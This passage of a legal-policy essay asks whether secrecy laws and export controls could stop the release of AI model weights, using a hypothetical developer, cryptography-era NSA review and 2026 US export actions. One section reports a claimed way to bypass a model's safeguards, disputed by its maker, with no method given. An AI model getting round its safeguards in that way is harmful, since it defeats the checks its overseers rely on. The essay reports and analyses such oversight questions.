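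The total rises mainly because agencies renew old orders and lift few. In 2021 they lifted none. Most of the new orders behind the 2024 jump came from the Navy (168) and the Air Force (113). Not counting nine of foreign origin, orders on classified work rose from 8 to 94 that year, so much of the increase probably involved defence contractors. The increase isn't evidence that the government had begun to use the Act against private technology companies.

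The private share is harder to interpret. It was around half in 2018, 2020 and 2021, fell to almost nothing in 2022, and partly recovered in 2023. These swings may reflect how officials recorded the orders as much as whom the orders targeted. The yearly counts also give the private share only for new orders, so they don't show how many of the 6,543 orders in force apply to people like Marlow's engineers.

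### Compensation and the 75% rule

The owner of a secret invention can claim compensation for the damage the order causes and for the government's use of the invention. The owner can claim from the agency only after USPTO gives notice that the application would be ready to become a patent if not for the order. The agency can settle the claim for the full amount, and a settlement is final. If they can't agree, the agency may still pay up to 75% of what it considers just compensation, and the owner may sue for the rest.

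The 75% cap limits the agency's advance payment but not the owner's total recovery. Suppose the agency puts the owner's loss at $4 million. Without a settlement, it can pay at most $3 million. If it pays that amount and a court later sets just compensation at $10 million, the owner receives another $7 million.

Maune reports an argument that withholding the remaining quarter of the compensation is an unconstitutional taking, and he proposes removing the cap. The inventor's right to sue answers much of that argument, but suing costs money, and in *Constant v. United States* the court refused to reimburse an inventor's legal expenses.

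An owner who hasn't applied to the agency can instead wait for the patent and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but that may take decades. *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (Braden, 2008) describes an order on night-vision equipment that ran from April 1986 to September 2000, and the patent didn't issue until October 2002.

Few owners have received anything. Maune cites congressional hearings from 1980, according to which inventors filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1979, and nine led to a payment. The lawsuits have mostly gone badly too:

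| Case | Invention | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Farrand Optical*, 1955–1963 | Military sight | Judgment of over $650,000; a later dispute over which court could hear the case ended in the company's favour |
| *Constant*, 1980–1982 | Automatic vehicle identification | Allowed to sue, but recovered nothing |
| *Weiss*, 2001 | Sensors in aircraft wings | Recovered nothing |
| *Honeywell*, 2008–2010 | Night-vision equipment | Appeal court held that the company could sue and sent the case back |
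| *Hornback*, 1998 and 2010 | Not described in the rulings' summaries | Dismissed because he had not finished his claim with the agency; a later claim for use after the patent issued also failed |
| *Linick*, 2012 | Shells that correct their own course | Recovered nothing |
| *Damnjanovic*, 2014–2015 | Subject of an Air Force order | Settled for $63,000 |

An agency's valuation can be far from a court's, as in *Farrand Optical*, where the Defense Department had offered the company $30,000. An appeal court threw out the judgment in 1962 on the ground referred to in the title of a law review note, *Patents-Procedure-Applicability of Invention Secrecy Act Where Government Use of Invention is Authorized*. Moore, one of the appeal judges, later recounted that the full court then split equally, which upheld the company's right to sue in the court where it had filed.

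In other cases the main obstacle was proof. Courts require evidence of "actual damage", although the Act mentions only "damage". James Linick, an engineer, claimed $2.5 million and could show that a Swedish company had paid $2 million for some of his earlier patents. Judge Wheeler rejected the claim because Linick had tried for years before the first order to interest buyers and had found none. That reason was fair on those facts, but an inventor who receives an order early may never be able to describe the invention to a customer, and so may never get the evidence a court requires. Asking for a permit to disclose would help, and the court in *Constant* counted the inventor's failure to ask for one against him.

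Marlow would face both delay and difficulty proving its losses. Linick waited more than five years after his first order before USPTO told him that his application was otherwise allowable. Because Marlow planned to give its weights away, it would struggle to show lost sales. A developer with signed contracts for related services would have a stronger claim. Anyone who copied this scheme into an AI law would have to decide whether to compensate developers for blocked free releases.

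### Why a weights file usually escapes

Without a patent application, the Commissioner has nothing to refer to the agencies and nobody can issue a secrecy order, however dangerous the model. Developers have little reason to include weights in an application. A patent has to explain how to make and use an invention, and applicants in this field usually do that by describing a method or a system's structure. The weights, which are billions of numbers from one training run, add little to such a description.

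Weights are also awkward to patent. American patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and a bare file of numbers isn't clearly any of these. A developer could try to claim a computer that stores a particular set of weights, but a competitor might avoid the claim by changing the numbers with a little more training.

A company that runs a closed model can protect its weights as a trade secret, which requires no filing. Maune warned in 2012 that inventors who expected poor compensation for secrecy orders might choose trade secrecy over patents. He wasn't writing about AI, but trade secrecy is an easier choice for an AI company than for a manufacturer, because an AI company can sell a model's answers without handing over the model. Open-weight developers give up secrecy for their weights but can still keep their training methods secret.

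Even a developer that wants a patent can avoid most of the risk by publishing first. American law generally lets inventors file up to a year after they publish. Marlow could release its weights on day 21, describe its method in a paper the same day and file months later. Any order would then cover something already public, though Marlow would lose patent rights in many other countries.

### A patent application on the training method

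The government's case is strongest if a developer files a patent application before releasing the model. Suppose Marlow has applied for a patent on a new training method and used that method to train the model it plans to publish. A secrecy order on the method would forbid Marlow to disclose the invention "or material information with respect thereto". The government could argue that the weights are such information because they result directly from the method, show how well it works and may let an expert infer how it operates. The USPTO's view that an order covers unpublished details would support this argument.

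How far releasing a model's weights would disclose an invention depends on what the patent application describes. If the invention is a new architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model), users need to know that architecture to run the file, so releasing the weights in usable form would disclose much of the invention. The same is true of a new way to compress the weights. But if the invention is a rule for choosing the order of the training texts, the weights may reveal almost nothing about it, just as a metal part may not reveal how a factory hardened it. A sensible test would be whether a competent engineer could learn a significant part of the method from the released file.

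Marlow would have a good argument against a secrecy order even if the file did reveal something. An agency can ask for an order only if it concludes that publishing the application or granting the patent would be detrimental to national security. The tester worries that the model may combine nuclear facts, but a patent on a general training method needn't contain any of those facts. If officials thought the method was harmless and the model dangerous, they would have no proper ground for an order. If they thought the method would help a foreign military train better models, they could order secrecy, but the order would protect the method and not the model's nuclear knowledge.

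The phrase "with respect thereto" also seems to refer to information about the invention, not to everything made with it. An order on a machine tool wouldn't naturally cover every part the tool cuts. Because breaking an order is a crime, a court would probably resolve serious doubt about the phrase in Marlow's favour. The government's argument is therefore plausible for an architecture but weak for a method that leaves no readable trace.

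The order might also violate the First Amendment, but courts have not settled that question. Two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, argued that an Air Force order had unlawfully silenced them, but the judge dismissed the argument because the Air Force's secrecy orders were no longer in force. The Federation of American Scientists found few constitutional challenges to the Act, and none had changed it.

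Timing matters as much as the wording. In the cases that give exact dates, orders came months after filing: 174 days for Honeywell's application, 184 for Linick's first and 135 for his two later ones. The Act doesn't require such delays, but on this record an application that Marlow filed on day 1 would be unlikely to produce an order by day 21. An earlier application could:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
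| 1 May 2026 | Marlow applies for a patent on its architecture and training method |
| 1 June 2026 | USPTO refers the application to the defence agencies |
| 1 October 2026 (day 1) | The tester reports the possible nuclear answer |
| 12 October 2026 (day 12) | A secrecy order reaches Marlow, 164 days after filing |
| 21 October 2026 (day 21) | Planned release |
| 1 November 2026 | Without the order, Marlow could have started filing abroad without a licence |
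| 12 October 2027 | The order ends unless the Commissioner renews it |

Marlow could publish lawfully under this Act until the order reached it on 12 October. A company that suspected an order was coming would therefore have a reason to release early.

From 12 October, Marlow would have nine days to decide. It could request a permit to publish the weights, explaining why they don't reveal the method, or petition to end the order, but the rules set no deadline for answering either request. Withdrawing the patent application might not help, because nothing in the Act ends an order when an application is withdrawn. If Marlow published anyway, its staff could go to prison if a court disagreed with their reading of "material information". Most companies would probably postpone the release, even with a good legal argument.

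Forty outside researchers have last year's weights. If those weights used the same architecture, Marlow might have to warn the Americans among them and report the foreigners to the USPTO. A competitor that had developed a similar model but had not filed a patent application could publish it the next day.

### Inventions useful for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy

The Atomic Energy Act has its own patent rules, which partly close this gap for nuclear inventions. Section 151 (42 U.S.C. 2181) forbids patents on inventions that are useful solely in atomic weapons. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities* lists the section alongside the Invention Secrecy Act among American security exceptions to patent rights. Someone who invents a weapon component therefore has little reason to apply for a patent, and officials might never hear of the invention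 without an application.

Section 151 deals with this by requiring anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to send the Department of Energy a complete description. The description is due within 180 days after the person first learns, or has reason to believe, that the invention is useful in that way. Filing a patent application within that time also satisfies the duty. The USPTO must notify the Department of applications that seem to disclose such inventions.

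The Atomic Energy Act also has a 75% rule, but it differs from the one for secrecy orders. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent application disclosures*, the government must pay the owner of a private patent application if it gives Restricted Data from that application to another country. An owner who rejects the amount still receives exactly 75% of it and can sue for more. When a secrecy order on a nuclear invention ends, any Restricted Data in the application remains restricted.

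The reporting duty could apply to the tester's page if it describes a new and workable idea, but it isn't clear who would have to report it. The duty falls on a person who makes an invention or discovery, and a language model isn't a person. The Department could argue that the tester made the discovery by prompting the model and recognising the value of its answer. Marlow could reply that nobody there invented anything, especially since they can't confirm that the answer is right.

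The duty would be harder to apply to the weights file itself. A general model is useful in nuclear engineering in roughly the way a spreadsheet is, and a reading that required reports on both would be unworkable. The duty would apply much more naturally to a model that a company had built specifically to design reactors.

If the tester did make a reportable discovery on 1 October 2026, the report would be due by 30 March 2027, more than five months after the planned release. The tester would also only have to inform the Department, so any ban on publishing the page would have to come from the rules on Restricted Data.

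## The attempt to extend secrecy law to cryptography, 1977–1981

In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to bring private research on cryptography under government control. (The NSA is separate from the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency.) Governments had long dominated cryptography, the science of putting messages into secret form. But by 1977 university researchers and small companies were doing original work on it without access to classified information, partly because businesses wanted to protect data in computers and on telephone lines. Academics had just invented public-key cryptography, in which a user can publish the key for encrypting messages and keep secret a different key for reading them.

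NSA staff began with informal pressure. In April 1977, two officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, they suggested that a presidential directive gave NSA control over cryptographic work. NSF had already checked and found no such directive covering research. The visitors said they would have to get a law passed.

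That summer an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned an engineers' society that papers at its next symposium might break arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would give the presenters legal backing. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own.

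### Two secrecy orders

George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device with help from an NSF grant. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977, and on 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that NSA had requested. He first heard about it by telephone, while several students were in the room. He had to report the names of those who had received his technical report, though his department might already have sent it to anyone who asked. He also worried that he would have to prove he hadn't leaked it.

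The university's chancellor asked NSF for help, newspapers took up the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Bremer (1978), who was on the applicant's side, wrote in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* that they had not used the formal procedure for challenging an order, and that the university administration's own contacts had apparently got the order lifted.

NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle management, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. NSA may also have had no right to request the order. If a government agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request one, and NSF had paid for Davida's research. The House committee thought showing such applications to other agencies contradicted the plain meaning of the Invention Secrecy Act.

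Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler for telephones and radios. They applied for a patent on 20 October 1977, and their secrecy order came at about the same time as Davida's. This time Inman made the decision himself. According to NSA's internal history, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's research and communications security staff opposed an order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that so many unclassified systems already used the same technique that it was too late to impose secrecy on that ground alone. The operations staff thought the invention was dangerous, and Inman sided with them because he preferred to "err on the side of national security".

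Nicolai's group wanted to sell the scrambler, and they fought the order in public. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, they took their story to *Science*, which published it in September 1978. Senator Warren Magnuson asked the Secretary of Commerce to give them a hearing. NSA never heard their case, but it announced that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived", and the Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October. That left the inventors nine days to apply for patents abroad and still benefit from their American filing date. Inman later complained that the publicity had helped them market the device.

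Both orders came roughly six months after filing, close to the delays in the *Honeywell* and *Linick* cases, and both ended without a court ruling. The inventors could tell the press about an order without revealing how their devices worked, and this protected them better than anything in the Act.

Inman then required a board of senior employees to agree before NSA requested another order. By March 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. The government had kept some of its most important cryptographic inventions out of the patent system. In 1937 an army patent board decided that two inventions by the cryptologist William Friedman were too important for even a secret patent application.

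### Inman's case for a new law

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He indicated that the agency would like powers similar to those the Atomic Energy Commission had held over private nuclear work.

He explained why in a speech the following January. If American researchers published ways of breaking codes, foreign governments might learn that their own codes were weak and replace them. Researchers might also publish principles that NSA was using to protect American communications. Wallerstein adds that codes and machines stay in use for decades, so new theoretical work could make them obsolete early. Some equipment in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War.

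Inman said the existing laws did little to prevent this. Export rules covered equipment and information directly related to it. The Invention Secrecy Act applied only to inventors who sought patents. He knew of no law that limited the publication of private cryptographic research within the United States.

He proposed that any new restriction cover only a "central core" of critical information. The government would have to prove its case, get approval from a court, perhaps a special one that could handle secrets, and promptly compensate people for their losses. These safeguards would have been stronger than those in either existing law.

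NSA later put a harsher plan to researchers. Pierce (1984) writes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that NSA suggested either reviewing papers before publication or prosecuting authors afterwards. By his account, both versions would have made it a crime to publish without NSA's permission, and neither defined the core of information it covered.

Inman also couldn't show researchers his evidence. At a House hearing in March 1980, he said the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information through publication, but he could not describe them. He added that the government had already examined every idea that public researchers had produced. NSA was more worried about what they might do in the next ten years, so it was asking for power over research that nobody outside the government had yet done.

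### The researchers' objections and the House report

Inman was willing to leave basic research alone and restrict only its applications. Davida told the hearing that the two often differed little in computer science, because someone with a microprocessor could turn an abstract idea into an encryption machine almost overnight. Inman conceded that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, and said that regulation wouldn't work unless researchers agreed to it.

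Martin Hellman of Stanford University, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, argued that secrecy would gain the United States little because only developing countries still lacked secure equipment, and they were catching up. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that NSA could break only 4% of the messages it intercepted. That figure was an outsider's guess, and a small share of messages can still be very valuable. Hellman's stronger argument was that the United States depended on computers more than any other country, so it had the most to lose if its banks and businesses had only weak encryption.

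In May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought a review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with their view of the existing rules.

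NSA also tried to influence research through its funding. In August 1980 NSF told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist, that it would not pay for parts of his project because NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused NSA's money because he feared that the agency might classify his work and cut off the grant if he objected. NSF gave him a grant that December, but he had to let it review any results that might need classification, and he had to wait up to 60 days for a decision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same terms for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording.

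In a report that same month, the House committee found no law that gave NSA control over private cryptographic research and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were born classified. But it warned that regulations or agreements could give them that status if Congress did nothing.

None of its recommendations on cryptography called for a new secrecy law. It wanted NSA's director to decide personally on every request for a secrecy order. It told NSA to give reasons whenever it asked authors not to publish, and told NSF to resist NSA's security-based involvement in NSF's cryptography grants. It also asked the State Department to rewrite the export rules to meet the constitutional objections, and the Justice Department to check whether a voluntary review of papers would violate the First Amendment.

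### Voluntary review of papers

A group of researchers and university administrators was already working on such a review. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in response to the Davida order and Inman's call for a dialogue. The group's nine members included Davida and NSA's general counsel. Its chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's university when the order arrived.

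The group had to decide whether to accept NSA's claim of a danger that the agency couldn't explain to people without security clearances. In May 1980 it voted seven to one to work on a system of restraint and decide later whether it was desirable. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed.

In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial. Wallerstein describes the procedure:

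1. NSA would consult the scientific societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see.
2. Authors would send NSA their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. NSA would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
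5. The author and the journal could still publish whatever they liked.

Only Davida dissented. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By 1982 NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so this was probably a third or more of its output since the group's proposal. NSA raised security concerns about two of the papers, and both times the parties reached an agreement. Pierce nevertheless considers the scheme a failure, and quotes the writer James Bamford's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Bamford's judgement seems too strong, given the share of papers that NSA handled.

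But the scheme was fragile. Many researchers disliked it on principle, and Pierce reports that NSA threatened to enforce restrictive laws if they didn't cooperate. NSA disliked it too, because a journal's reviewers received each paper when the agency did. The agency most feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might get out before anyone could stop it, and expected this risk to grow as commercial interest brought more people into the field. The scheme worked, to the extent it did, because a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another were willing to cooperate. Newcomers from industry had less reason to cooperate, which probably explains why the scheme faded.

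*An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean 2015) reports that Inman later thought he should have been less concerned about the research.

### What carries over to model weights

Marlow's legal position is much like that of the cryptographers who didn't apply for patents. If its model's dangerous ability had nothing to do with nuclear technology, the government would face the same gap that Inman described in 1979. The government would also lack the influence over Marlow that grants gave it over Adleman.

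Cryptography also had a growing civilian market. American exports of cryptographic devices rose from $800,000 in fiscal 1978 to $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, and by the early 1980s the country's banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer. Keeping the research secret would have left some of that money less well protected. Hellman's argument about this harm applies to AI when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, as with a model that finds flaws in software. Marlow can't make much use of it for the tester's page, since few civilians need a description of a nuclear weapon. But an order against the whole file would harm civilians in a similar way.

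Model weights, like technical reports, are easy to copy. Davida couldn't say who had his report, and a developer would have the same trouble with weights that were already circulating.

Foreign competition weakens the case for secrecy in both fields, but perhaps less in AI. A foreign mathematician could reproduce a result in cryptography with little equipment, whereas few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models. Withholding the weights of such a model might therefore delay foreign rivals for longer than suppressing a paper would have. This advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper and disappears once a foreign developer releases a comparable model. Marlow may not have this advantage at all, because its model learned from text that anyone can collect and could be well behind the most advanced ones.

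The high cost of training also keeps the number of developers small, so officials could deal with each of them directly, as NSA did with the cryptographers. But many more people can modify published weights, and a review of the original developers wouldn't cover them.

The greatest difference from a paper is that a weights file is ready to use. Someone who read about Davida's device still had to build one, even if that was getting easier, while someone who downloads Marlow's weights can start asking the model questions the same day. This makes the danger more immediate and the release look less like an exchange of ideas, although courts have since treated some computer code as speech.

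The Study Group's method is hard to copy for model weights. NSA could read a paper and ask the author to remove a paragraph, but officials cannot read a weights file or cut out the part that worries them. They would also need expertise in every field where the model might be dangerous, whereas NSA used cryptography in its own work and could judge the papers itself. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that other sciences lacked this advantage.

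Reviewing papers that were already circulating was a tolerable risk when only two of 46 caused concern. A review of model weights would have to finish before their release. If Marlow had to wait the 60 days allowed in Adleman's grant, it would miss its planned release date by more than five weeks.

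## How the United States restricted AI models in 2026 without either law

The NSA's review of cryptography papers depended on authors agreeing to submit them. In June 2026 the government proposed a similar voluntary review for AI models. Ten days later it forced one company to withdraw two models, using export controls rather than the Atomic Energy Act or the Invention Secrecy Act. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules restricting the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders.

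### A voluntary review with classified benchmarks

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order is mostly about computer security. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. They can also give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That limited release may come well before the public one.

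The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or publishing AI models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. The criteria are too narrow for Marlow, because its tester is worried about nuclear information, and a model can be dangerous in that way without being good at hacking.

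### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration that Thursday about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. On Friday Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

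Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the reported technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute.

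Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, and outsiders couldn't check either side's account. Three days after the letter, Hoefer (2026) wrote in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything known about it was second-hand. At least one security researcher who had seen the underlying work called it defensive research. A single-source report suggested that officials were also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised that concern with it.

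The government eased the restrictions in stages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the restriction on Fable at the end of June. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Fable had been unavailable for 19 days, almost as long as Marlow has before its planned release.

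OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to and it didn't need a letter. It waited until July for the administration to approve a wider release.

### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department never published the letter in the Federal Register, but Bloomberg made the text available on 16 June. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable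 risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the letter easily. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The definition includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, and the word helps the government no more than "model" does in section 2274 of the Atomic Energy Act. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign person.

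Commerce also had to treat use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. It had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters think it lacks that power now. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. That would help Commerce show it had a reason to act, but wouldn't give it legal authority it lacked.

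Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, filing the case on 23 June according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the suit once access returned. The *Progressive* case and the two cryptography orders had also ended before any court issued a final ruling.

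### Export controls compared with the two secrecy laws

| | Export-control letter of June 2026 | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | About one day after the reported telephone call | Ten days from receiving the article to a temporary court order in 1979 | 135 to 184 days after filing, in the court cases that give exact dates |
| Trigger | Commerce's finding of a national security risk | Data on one of three nuclear subjects | A patent application whose publication would be detrimental to national security |
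| Secrecy of the criteria | Public regulations; private letter and evidence | Public definition; many secret classification guides | Public statute; current screening criteria not released |
| Reach inside the United States | Foreign nationals; in practice everyone, because Anthropic couldn't screen its users | Anyone who has the data | The owner and others who know of the order |
| Court review | Very limited, and only after the letter takes effect | A judge must grant the injunction | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with no further appeal in the Act |
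| Compensation | No scheme | No scheme that clearly covers a weights file | A claim against the agency, though few owners have received anything |

The letter was fast because Commerce didn't have to persuade a judge first. An export letter binds the company as soon as it arrives, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum under section 2274(b). To overturn the letter, the company has to persuade a judge, which is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or, as Legion did, that it exceeded its powers.

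Commerce could also act on much broader grounds than either secrecy law allows. It could act against a hacking model, which would usually fall outside both laws. Officials didn't have to show that Fable contained a secret, so they didn't have to decide what it means for a weights file to "contain" one.

The effect inside the United States was partly accidental. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in America as a "deemed export" to that person's country. On ChinaTalk, the former official Chris McGuire said the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because of the burden on American business. The June letter applied the rule in full. American citizens lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else.

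### What export rules can do about published weights

Anthropic could obey within hours, and restore the models just as easily, because both ran on its own servers. If Fable had been an open-weight release, people would have been downloading it for three days before the letter arrived, so Commerce would have been too late even though it acted about a day after the telephone call.

Export rules generally don't apply to software or technology that is already available to the public without restriction. A January 2025 rule controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights, and the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce it. The military intelligence provision applies only to items subject to the export regulations, so it wouldn't normally cover a file that anyone can already download.

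Marlow's weights are not yet public, and Commerce could send it a letter on day 2. The regulations include a similar provision for nuclear end uses, which would fit the tester's report better than the one on military intelligence. Commerce wouldn't have to stretch the meaning of "export" as far as it did with Anthropic, since a foreigner who downloads the file receives a copy. But Marlow could argue that posting a file for everyone is publication, which takes the file outside the rules. Commerce would reply that the file is unpublished until the upload. The June letter didn't test this question. Marlow would also have a stronger First Amendment argument than a company that sells access to a service, because the letter would block a publication before any judge had seen the evidence.

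Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights, but only if applied at the right points. The most obvious point is before release, when a single company holds the weights. After release, a foreign user still needs enough computing power to run the model, so controls on advanced chips may have some effect. That effect would be greater for a very large model than for one that runs on an ordinary office computer.

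Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. An article in Just Security adds that controls on open models would force developers to check who was downloading them. This would end open access, the article argues, and do little about misuse within the United States. Marlow could in theory give its weights only to Americans who proved their citizenship, but any of them could then post the file anywhere.

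American controls also can't withdraw a Chinese developer's model. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Fable was unavailable or about to be. According to the National Law Review, U.S. government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models. Sanctions might at least discourage American companies from hosting these models.

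### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House told leading AI companies how the voluntary review would work, but it did not release the framework document. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the next day that the review would exclude open models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave more detail in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people who had spoken to the American press. The framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities. Developers and officials may disagree about what that phrase means, although the sources expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to qualify. Open models could come under review later if their abilities improved sharply.

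That last provision has a weakness, because an open model's file can't be withdrawn by the time a post-release review takes place. The exemption is easier to defend if open models are always well behind the closed models officials have already examined.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. In his view, the June letter showed every developer what might happen if it refused a request, and OpenAI's delayed launch showed that the threat worked. He thinks the letter starkly contradicts section 3(c). Politically he has a point, but section 3(c) limits only how people may read that section of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, and Commerce claimed to be using one of them.

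Conner works for a left-leaning research organisation that opposes much of what the administration does, and he bases part of his case on the administration's other disputes with Anthropic. Yet he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He objects mainly to the secrecy. With no public rules, he writes, officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other, and nobody would know. He wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, whatever legal power a president uses.

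The administration has a reasonable argument for classifying the benchmarks, because test questions about hacking could help attackers, and developers who knew the questions could train their models to get the desired score. But this doesn't explain why the rest of the framework is secret. The government could publish who must be asked to take part, how long a review lasts and who makes the decision without revealing the tests. Even the Atomic Energy Act publicly defines the information it restricts and has a public procedure.

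CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

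### Open models at the end of 2026

By early December there was no public sign that the White House had added open models to the framework. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes an administration official who on 24 November described "strong support" for open models as long-standing policy. The administration's reason is that open models give startups a cheaper and more dependable alternative to buying access from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

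Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had urged the government in a letter earlier in the year to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Anthropic declined to sign it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that capable open-weight models could help people use publicly available information to develop biological weapons. Marlow's tester has much the same worry about nuclear weapons. Both men have money at stake, since open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and compete with Anthropic's paid models.

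The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, but that the form of any AI policy is unclear. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called again for tighter rules on 30 November (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). For now, the framework doesn't call for a company in Marlow's position to submit its model.

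## Drafting an AI secrecy law from the two models

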